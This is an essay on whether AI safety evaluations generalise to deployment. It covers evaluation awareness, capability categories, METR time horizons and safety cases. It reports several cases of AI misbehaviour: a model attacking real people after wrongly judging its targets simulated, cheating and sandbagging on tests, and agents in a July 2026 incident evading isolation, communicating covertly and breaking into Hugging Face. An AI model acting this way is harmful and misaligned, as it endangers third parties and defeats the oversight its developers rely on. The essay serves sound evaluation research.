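Souly and colleagues distinguish *environment-driven* awareness, which comes from unrealistic details such as fake tool responses, from *task-driven* awareness, which comes from the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind. The second may be unavoidable, but they argue that it is less of a problem, because an equally sensitive task in real use would make the model just as suspicious, so the test would still represent real use.

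This argument holds only if nothing else in the real situation shows the model that the situation is real. A model that wrongly suspects it is being tested can also be dangerous. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people.

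In the earlier case study, AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested. When it could reason before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Mentioning a possible test doesn't mean a model believed it was in one, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. Still, the absence of sabotage is weaker evidence of how the models would act given real opportunities than it would be if they had been unable to recognize the scenarios as tests.

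### Does detection change behavior?

A model might recognize a test without behaving any differently. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied evaluation awareness in 37 open models, most of them small. Of these, 24 recognized test conversations better than chance. The best had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Much of this ability was sensitivity to format. On a set of prompts that included casually worded tests and real requests laid out like benchmark questions, the best AUC was only 0.622.

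To see whether context affected behavior, the researchers gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, each in its original form and with four kinds of added framing. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a statistically significant change. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. The rate fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, as we would expect if models behave better when they are being evaluated. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real. The models seem to have become more careful whenever the prompt made the request sound serious.

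The models that were best at recognizing tests were also the least affected by the framings. Of the study's 15 correlations between measures of awareness and the framings' effects, only this one was significant. A model's score for detecting tests is therefore a poor guide to how much its behavior will differ between tests and real use.

More direct comparisons give mixed results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured moved success rates in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. These tests exaggerated the danger,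 but their results still don't carry over directly to real use.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increases covert harmful behavior and that adding awareness reduces it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment on a task where Anthropic's models tended to cheat. After peralice added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

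That experiment used one task and took a couple of days, so its results are tentative. They may also be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's results, because the added line hinted at what the test measured. But two successive versions of Fable differed, which is a good reason to repeat such comparisons for every new model.

### What the logs leave out

Even a perfect replay covers only the conversations in the sample. Williams and colleagues used chats only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from programs that outside developers build on the models. People may well choose a temporary chat for something they want to keep private, and outside developers can build products that work quite differently from ChatGPT. The forecasts don't cover misbehavior in any of the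 excluded traffic.

Old logs also can't contain uses that begin with the new model. Someone who has learned that a chatbot can't do their accounts will stop asking, so there will be few such requests to replay when a better model arrives. There will also be few requests that depend on a new tool. The replay also stops after one reply, so it misses any change in what users write next. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

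A sample of past use can be too small to show rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure misbehavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A forecast that is accurate for everyday misbehavior therefore offers little assurance about a rarer failure that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, much as importance sampling does for rare outputs. This would help with rare failures that old conversations can still trigger. But if a failure depends on an ability that no earlier model had, old conversations may not trigger it at all, and testers have to write tasks that do.

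## Do capability categories group tasks that a model passes or fails together?

When testers can't tell from records of past use whether a model has an ability, they write tasks for it and sort them into *capability categories*, such as hacking or biology. They test the model on some tasks from a category and then make a claim about the whole category, for example "This model can't carry out serious cyberattacks." That inference is justified only if the model tends to pass or fail the tasks in a category together.

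Evaluators draw these categories in four main ways.

| Grouped by | Example | What puts a task in the class | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Software security | Its topic | Easy and very hard tasks share a topic |
| Hazard | Help with cybercrime | What a person could do with the result | One hazard can draw on many subjects |
| Skills | Tasks that need careful reading of code | A rating of what the task demands | The raters may overlook a skill |
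| Human time | Tasks that take an expert one to two hours | How long skilled people took | Slow work for people may be easy for a model |

Finding a flaw in a bank's login page could belong to all four example classes. If a model finds the flaw, each class suggests a different set of other tasks that the model should be able to do.

### What a success proves and a failure doesn't

One genuine success is enough to prove that a model can do a task with the prompt, tools and number of attempts that the tester gave it. A failure shows only that the tester's effort to bring out what the model can do, called *elicitation*, didn't succeed. The same model might find the login flaw with a better prompt, a tool for running code, or more attempts. If it has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in six attempts only 26% of the time, but at least once in a hundred attempts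 99% of the time.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, elicits a model's capabilities. Its staff first try a new model on a small practice set of tasks. They choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. Afterward they check whether it cheated or ran out of tokens.

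Fine-tuning is a stronger form of elicitation. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls supervised fine-tuning, for instance on human demonstrations, the gold standard for arguing that a model can't do something. If the model still fails afterward, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least by the demonstrated methods. The paper considers failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a model's own successful attempts, so a model that never succeeds by chance gets no reward to learn from.

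A claim of inability should therefore list the prompting, tools, attempts and fine-tuning behind it. "This model can't hack" might become "With a terminal, a web browser, six attempts per task and no fine-tuning, this model solved none of our 40 hacking tasks." The longer version makes clear that the tests did not cover fine-tuned versions of the model.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that behavioral tests alone, even with thorough elicitation, can't certify that an ability is absent unless we assume the model is cooperating.

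### Item response theory

Psychologists have long studied whether the questions on an exam measure one ability or several. Their main tool is *item response theory*, which estimates the ability of each test taker and the properties of each question from the same table of results. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. In their version, the probability that model *m* gives the desired response to item *j* is

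$$P(x_{mj}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}.$$

θ*ₘ* is the model's ability. *bⱼ* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. *aⱼ* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance rises around that point. For an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 pass 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. If the discrimination is only 0.5, they pass 38%, 50% and 62% of the time, so the item says little about which model is better.

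If the formula fits a category with a single ability per model and fairly high discriminations, a model passes most tasks whose difficulty is below its ability and fails most tasks above it. The tasks are therefore ordered by difficulty, though the category isn't homogeneous. Passing a hard task is good evidence that the model will pass easier ones, and failing an easy task is good evidence that it will fail harder ones.

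Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the formula to each benchmark separately, which gave every model up to eight ability scores. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among the scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks in it |
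|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

These factors do not match the benchmarks' own categories. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench are all meant to test whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet they are spread over all three factors. A good "harm refusal" score on AdvBench is therefore only limited evidence of how the model would score on HarmBench.

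OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, is at the opposite end of the first factor because strict models refuse those requests too. Its scores correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Averaging all eight scores would hide this trade-off, and a model could raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind.

The third factor may partly reflect how researchers scored the answers. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC are scored by searching the response for set phrases. A model that declines requests in unusual wording could score badly on both, regardless of what it treats as harmful. The researchers warn that their names for the factors summarize statistical patterns that nobody has validated as real traits.

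The sample also limits the result. The factor analysis used only the 134 models with a valid score on every item, a small sample by the standards of human testing. Many of the models are closely related, and 36 of the original 192 are Alibaba's Qwen models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three. Most of these benchmarks also measure what a model is willing to do, so they can't show how its abilities group together.

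A fitted formula can also reveal some misleading results. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern, even if its total score looks normal. The researchers instructed models to behave with maximum caution during an evaluation, either on every item or only on some. A check for unlikely patterns, set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, flagged 90% to 97% of the models that were cautious on some items but only 35% of those that were cautious on every item. A model that is cautious on every item looks like a stricter model, so detecting it usually required comparing its ability score with an earlier one. Using both checks, the researchers detected at least 94% of each kind. They didn't test a model trained to evade the checks.

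### Sorting tasks by what they demand

Item response theory estimates a task's difficulty from many models' attempts at it, so it can't rate a task that no model has attempted. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method that rates each task from its content instead. It uses 18 written rubrics, each covering one kind of knowledge or thinking, to rate how much of that kind a fully competent solver would need. Level 0 means the task requires almost none, and 5+ means it requires more than the rubric's highest example.

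The resulting collection, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), contains 16,108 text items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). Each item has 18 ratings, for a total of 289,944.

Suppose a question about a drug dose requires level 1 arithmetic and level 4 medical knowledge. If a model usually handles arithmetic up to level 4 but medical knowledge only up to level 2, we should expect it to fail. If most questions on a medical benchmark are easy, the model's average score there could wrongly suggest that it would pass.

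In the 2025 paper, such predictions come from an *assessor*, a separate program that uses the ratings, along with a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, to estimate whether a given model will succeed. Its reported predictive power is high for new items, including items from tasks and benchmarks it hadn't seen. Capability categories need this kind of evidence because it tests whether the grouping works on cases that weren't used to create it.

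The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. If a "reasoning" benchmark mostly requires specialist knowledge, a low score on it doesn't show poor reasoning.

Six levels on each of 18 scales give about 10^14 possible combinations of demands, and ADeLe's 16,108 items can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The assessor therefore has to predict performance on most new combinations from similar ones in its training data. Its predictions may be less accurate for tasks that take an agent hours of work with tools, since ADeLe's items are text questions from public benchmarks. A task could also depend on something that none of the 18 rubrics covers.

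### Sorting tasks by how long they take people

METR sorts tasks by a single number, the time a skilled person needs.

1. Pay professionals to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For tasks without usable times, rely on estimates.
2. Run the model on every task several times, and score the results automatically.
3. Fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task.
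4. Find the length at which that chance is 50%. This is the model's *50% time horizon*.

If *h* is the horizon and *p(t)* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=-\beta\,\log_2\frac{t}{h}.$$

β measures how much harder tasks get as they get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts it at roughly 0.6 for the original set of software and research tasks. With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon would still succeed on 14% of 16-hour tasks and fail on 14% of 15-minute ones. A horizon of two hours is therefore a poor reason to rely on a model for every short task, or to rule out that it can do some very long ones.

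The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average over tasks, including some that the model always passes and some that it always fails. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Most of these tasks were therefore predictable once the model had been tested on them, but a task's length didn't show which group it was in.

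*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 228 tasks and 26 models. If results had depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. The time a task takes humans predicted its difficulty well over the whole range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

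Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest update to METR's measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months between 2019 and early 2025.

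The time horizon trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human task times were off by as much as different people's times vary.

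The way cheating is counted can change the estimate even more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. One success proves an ability only if the model did the task the tester intended. The older task set also had only five tasks of 16 hours or longer, so a few results could greatly change a strong model's estimate.

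Horizons also depend on the type of task. METR compared nine benchmarks in 2025, using estimated human times for several of them.

| Type of task | Horizon in 2025 | How it was changing |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and math contests | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes, or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Doubling at a similar rate |
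| Driving a Tesla | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Models were right over half the time even on hour-long videos |

These figures are old, but they vary enough to show why "two-hour tasks" is too broad a class by itself. Length can also be useless as a guide. A question about an hour-long video may depend on only a few moments, so it may take no more steps than a question about a short one. On a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no significant relation to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, though we might expect price to track difficulty.

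### Leaving a category out of the training data

A developer that wants to remove one dangerous capability from a model can leave material about it out of training. Suppose a company trains one version of a model on all its data and another without any material on cyberattacks, and the first version scores 90% on a hacking test while the second still scores 80%.

The company filtered cyberattack material out of the training data, but the model kept most of its hacking ability, possibly because hacking draws on skills that a model also learns from ordinary programming, such as reading code and working out why a program fails. Developers can't remove those skills without ruining the model for legitimate users. Some cyberattack material might also have slipped past the filter, and the two scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

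In this example, removing the material doubled the failure rate from 10% to 20%. If the newly failed tasks were the most dangerous ones, the change could matter more than the drop in the score suggests. We would need results for each task to know. If the company also published the model's weights, users could fine-tune it on the missing material, and the 80% score wouldn't show how well the fine-tuned model would do.

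### One general ability or many separate ones?

Hacking ability would be hard to remove by itself if a single general ability accounted for most capability scores, and there is a fair amount of evidence that one does. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that scores on capability benchmarks correlate strongly, and that earlier researchers could compress leaderboards to 1% to 3% of their items. When Nguyen and Fithian gave each model a single ability score for all 228 of METR's tasks, those scores rose almost exactly in step with METR's published horizons. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

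However, a general factor describes how models differ from each other. The comparisons include models of very different ages and sizes, and the newer and larger ones tend to be better at nearly everything. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size would correlate well with vocabulary because both increase with age, even though learning words doesn't make feet grow. Similarly, abilities can correlate strongly across models even if any one model is much better at some things than at others.

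*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes some open-ended tasks in METR's November update. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They do much better at coding and math, where developers can train them by reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers.

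OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at agents doing the company's own research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

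These averages hide large differences between kinds of work that people would put in the same category, "AI research". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

A time horizon of a work week on METR's tasks suggests much greater ability than a success rate below 50% on two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons and finds that estimates based on METR's data are 33 times those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which may explain some of the gap. But METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most real work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring,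 and agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

Models with high general scores still have these gaps. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

Because abilities tend to rise together, a new model that is much better at programming than its predecessor may also be better at hacking, even if nobody trained it to hack. The older model's failure on hacking tasks is then a poor guide to what the new one can do. A large rise in general ability is a good reason to repeat the tests in every dangerous category.

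Because a model's abilities are uneven, a general score can't replace tests of each category. Evaluators also need to divide each category further, for example by whether a program can check the answer, and sample tasks from every part. A high score on short hacking exercises with a clear goal is weak evidence that a model can plan a long attack on an unfamiliar company.

A model's weakness at one part of an attack is only limited reassurance, because a person could make up for it. A model that can write the attack code but can't choose a good target will fail at the whole task when it works alone, but a criminal who is good at choosing targets and can't program could use it to write the code.

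## How does a safety case carry a claim from tests to deployment?

A developer that has tested a model on hacking tasks still has to argue that releasing it is safe. Engineers in many other industries set out such arguments, with the evidence for them, in a *safety case*. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

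*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed example that a developer could use to argue that a model is too weak at hacking to add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks. The top *claim* might be that the model can't help an amateur attack a power grid. *Evidence*, such as test scores or expert opinion, supports the most specific claims, and *arguments* connect those to the top one. A *defeater* is a reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, because their company wants to release the model, evaluators might have picked tasks it does badly on.

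### Two steps that change the class

Nobody can test the top claim directly, because it covers any amateur and any power grid. The safety case has to support it with claims about other classes, continuing until it reaches a class that somebody has tested. Goemans and colleagues mainly use two kinds of step to do this.

*Decomposition* divides a class *A* into parts. If the claim holds for every part, it holds for *A*, provided that

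$$A \subseteq A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_n.$$

*Substitution* replaces *A* with a different class *B* that is easier to test. If the model fails at the tasks in *B*, it can't do those in *A*, provided that

$$\text{the model fails at } B \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the model can't do } A.$$

Each formula is a *side-claim*, the assumption that justifies the step. Running the model on every task in *B* wouldn't show that *B* represents *A*, so a side-claim needs support other than those test results.

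Decomposition needs extra care when the claim is about acceptable risk, because risks add up. If ten kinds of disaster each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one could be as high as 10%. A developer might accept each of the ten risks separately but not the total.

### From cyber risk to a test score

The table follows one branch of the template from overall risk to a test result.

| Step | What the claim is about afterward | Side-claim |
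|---|---|---|
| Decompose overall risk | Cyber risk, with separate claims for areas such as biological weapons and loss of control | The list includes every major area, and the combined risk is acceptable |
| Decompose cyber risk | Conventional attacks, with a separate claim for novel ones | Every attack is conventional or novel |
| Decompose conventional attacks | *Risk models*, each with an attacker, a method and a target | The list includes the easiest ways to cause unacceptable harm |
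| Substitute proxy tasks | Two sets of hacking exercises | A model that fails them poses no concern under that risk model |
| Decompose the ways of testing | Setups such as a person using the model, or an agent working alone | The setups cover how an attacker would use the model |
| Substitute a test result | The model's score in one setup | The evaluators brought out everything the model can do that matters for this risk |

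In the template's main example, the attacker is a technical person with no hacking expertise looking for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The model must not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. The proxy tasks require finding a hidden string of text, so software can score them.

Evaluators first need to know how well people in each tier do on the exercises with only an internet search. If apprentices solve 40% of the exercises, a score below 40% supports the claim that the model can't turn a non-expert into an apprentice. However, volunteers in a study may be less determined than real criminals. The model might also fail both sets of exercises but still help someone who can connect the parts of an attack.

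Under the template, developers should evaluate at least the easiest risk models, on the grounds that a model that can't help with simple attacks probably can't help with harder ones. This is reasonable if attacks that are harder for people are generally harder for models too, but that assumption is risky when a model's abilities are so uneven that the time tasks take people hardly predicts which short tasks the model will fail.

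The last step depends on elicitation. The evaluators may not have tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Fine-tuning the model on good demonstrations helps with both problems, but a government might have a private collection of software flaws that would make better training data than anything the evaluators have. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark conservatively to allow for this. They also assume, without offering evidence, that too little effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might understate what a model can do.

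### The attacks nobody can list

The division into conventional and novel attacks covers every attack, because "novel" is defined as anything that isn't conventional. The difficulty then lies with the novel attacks, which evaluators can't list, sample or write proxy tasks for.

Goemans and colleagues therefore rely on monitoring after release to deal with novel attacks. The developer has to show that it would notice a new kind of attack and revise the safety case in response, and that it could take the model offline quickly. They mention two defeaters: an attack could do its damage before anyone responds, and a company has strong financial reasons not to withdraw its product. If the company has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

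Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. They are right, because the template's claim is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, and good monitoring shows at most that the developer would stop such attacks after they begin.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adds to the argument a claim that the developer will need at most seven days to detect a novel kind of attack and take the model offline: one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to withdraw the model. A company could rehearse these steps. But somebody still has to argue that no novel attack could do unacceptable harm within a week, which is hard to do for attacks that nobody can describe. Barrett and colleagues' method also requires a risk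 assessment of any remaining doubt about the monitoring itself, but they find that nobody can properly assess the risk of missing an unknown attack. They suggest putting more emphasis on society's resilience to attacks that monitoring misses.

### How doubts add up

Suppose a developer is 90% confident that it has chosen the right risk models, 90% confident that the proxy tasks represent them, and 90% confident that the tests brought out the model's full ability. If the three doubts are independent, its confidence in the whole chain should be

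$$0.9\times 0.9\times 0.9 = 72.9\%.$$

The doubts may well not be independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that parts of a safety case often share a team, a budget and the same information. A team that underestimates AI agents could leave out an important risk model, choose unsuitable tasks and stop eliciting too early, all because of one mistaken belief. In the extreme case, the three steps always hold or fail together, and confidence in the chain is 90%. At the other extreme, no two steps ever fail together, and it is only 70%. In general, if *pᵢ* is the confidence in step *i*,

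$$1-\sum_i(1-p_i)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{every step holds})\;\le\;\min_i p_i.$$

Shared causes can therefore make a chain more reliable than the product suggests, but they make backup arguments less reliable. Two arguments for the same conclusion that each have a 10% chance of failing will both fail 1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if the same mistaken belief causes both failures.

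Barrett and colleagues applied the product and the lower bound to the seven-day claim, which has seven components. With either method, each component needs a confidence of about 99.3% for the claim to reach 95%. They expect this to be very hard, and the seven-day claim is a small part of the full safety case. Both methods also give more thorough arguments a lower total confidence, because writing down another uncertain assumption reduces the total even if the argument already depended on it.

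It is also unclear where the individual figures should come from. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts and estimate the probability that each of the template's eight defeaters holds. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, for a model that schemes its way past fine-tuning, was 19%. Ten repetitions gave similar results, which shows only that the method is repeatable. The seven similar figures give a developer little help in deciding which defeater to deal with first. The researchers expect further work on the safety case to weaken or remove most of the defeaters.

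*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigor. It proposes a written record of why people raised or later dismissed each defeater and what they were assuming, so that a reviewer could check the reasoning behind a figure. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case with a target of 1 in 10,000, but lists among the open defeaters that nobody has yet derived that figure or assessed the confidence in it.

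Developers also have a motive to find their own systems safe. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving other people, including outsiders, the explicit job of finding flaws. They mention an external review in which reviewers discovered that a missile defense system had a risk of accidental launch. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias toward confirming that the system was safe.

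### What AI developers can borrow from other industries

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and layout of safety cases but left out much of the practice. In established safety engineering, work on a safety case starts early in development and continues until the system is retired. AI safety cases have mostly been about whether a finished model passes its tests. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. Without the earlier work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made.

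This criticism matters for untested inputs because engineers who know why an engine part withstands one load have reason to expect it to withstand similar loads they haven't tested.

But AI developers know much less about how their design decisions affect the finished system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications, predictable behavior and known ways of failing. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not know when that firm changes the model. Records of a model's training would strengthen a safety case, but probably less than design records do in aviation.

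Lee and colleagues propose updating the safety case continuously. Where there is no agreed correct answer, they propose claiming only that the AI is no worse than the system it replaces. An AI that is no worse on average could still be much worse for a subgroup.

### Bounding the error rate by debate

A developer whose model is capable of serious harm needs a different kind of argument. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. Developers would train the agent by having two AI debaters argue about its answers. One breaks an answer down into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. A simulated human judge decides the debate, and training rewards the debaters accordingly. The safety case makes four main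 claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. When both play this way, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε is too low to cause an unacceptable outcome.

The failure rate is bounded even if the original training questions don't represent future ones, because the agent keeps training on the questions it receives in deployment.

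Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 0.1% of them, or one action, can be bad. If sabotage requires ten bad actions, the agent can't succeed. The limit has to hold within every run, because an average of 0.1% over 1,000 runs would allow one run in which every action was bad.

If a single bad action could cause a catastrophe, the fourth claim fails, since even one error is too many. The third claim fails too, because further training corrects a mistake only after the agent has made it. The developer would need other assurance that the agent won't behave well in training and then do harm when it gets a real opportunity. Buhl and colleagues suggest using debate to check possible actions before the agent takes one, but they expect this to solve only part of the problem.

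The argument is incomplete even where single mistakes are tolerable. A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them, and nobody can yet reliably rule this out. Buhl and colleagues say current techniques can't support a strong case of this kind.

Their sketch also relies on isolation. The agent works in an offline data center, which the company resets after each run so that the agent can't build on earlier sabotage. If the agent could reach the internet or leave messages for later runs, the number of bad actions in one run would no longer bound the harm.

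### The July 2026 escape

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case in which isolation failed. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards, its agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

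The agents were also supposed to be isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

A safety case for running these tests would have needed the side-claim that whatever the agents did would stay inside the test. If that were true, even a very capable and badly behaved agent could do little harm. But the tests were designed to measure hacking ability, and an agent that is good at hacking is also more likely to break out, so there was less reason to believe the side-claim as the agents did better.

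Tests of single agents would also have understated what these agents could do. METR found that the group reached milestones its members couldn't have reached alone. Testing agents singly is therefore a third reason a score can be misleadingly low, besides too little effort and sandbagging. Once agents share discoveries, their runs are also no longer independent trials.

OpenAI had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. It says one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. The attack began on July 11, and OpenAI's monitoring took eight days, until July 19, to raise the alarm that led to its discovery, while the seven-day plan for novel attacks allows one day for detection.

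Isolation can also fail even when the model doesn't try to break it. Anthropic found that a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet during tests in which it was supposed to have no access. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, which cites Anthropic's account, the earliest of these incidents occurred in April 2026, and they went undetected for about three months.

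### What developers argue now

The template's argument no longer works for the strongest models of late 2026, because it requires that they be unable to carry out serious cyberattacks even without safeguards. OpenAI now says that, without sufficient safeguards, its models can find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems. A developer can still make this argument for a much weaker model, or about a specific ability that even the strongest models lack.

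*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reworks an older safety case that relied on the model's inability to cause harm. The new version relies heavily on *control*, meaning safeguards that would prevent harm even if the model could otherwise cause it. Many of the defeaters it lists would be fatal to an argument from inability alone but do less damage to this one. One is that an AI might use strategies unlike any human's, so comparing it with human attackers could understate the risk. This defeater would also undermine the template's use of apprentices as a benchmark.

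Anthropic's reports show a similar change. In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was moderately confident that the model couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. It didn't consider this sufficient, even together with its view that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, so it also examined specific ways sabotage might happen. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that, in the six-month project, arguments from limited capability, good alignment and effective control all proved inadequate for current models.

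Later reports combine several incomplete arguments. METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 that considers eight pathways to disaster, such as hiding flaws in code or poisoning the training data of future models. Harm could still come through a ninth pathway, which is the same problem that novel cyberattacks pose. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judges the risk from unlisted pathways to be low, largely because its staff searched for others and found only these eight, but such a search is weak evidence about pathways that are hard to think of.

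The August report also keeps a narrower claim of inability, that the models probably can't evade the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Much of the report depends on this claim, because never having seen a model commit serious sabotage is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden it.

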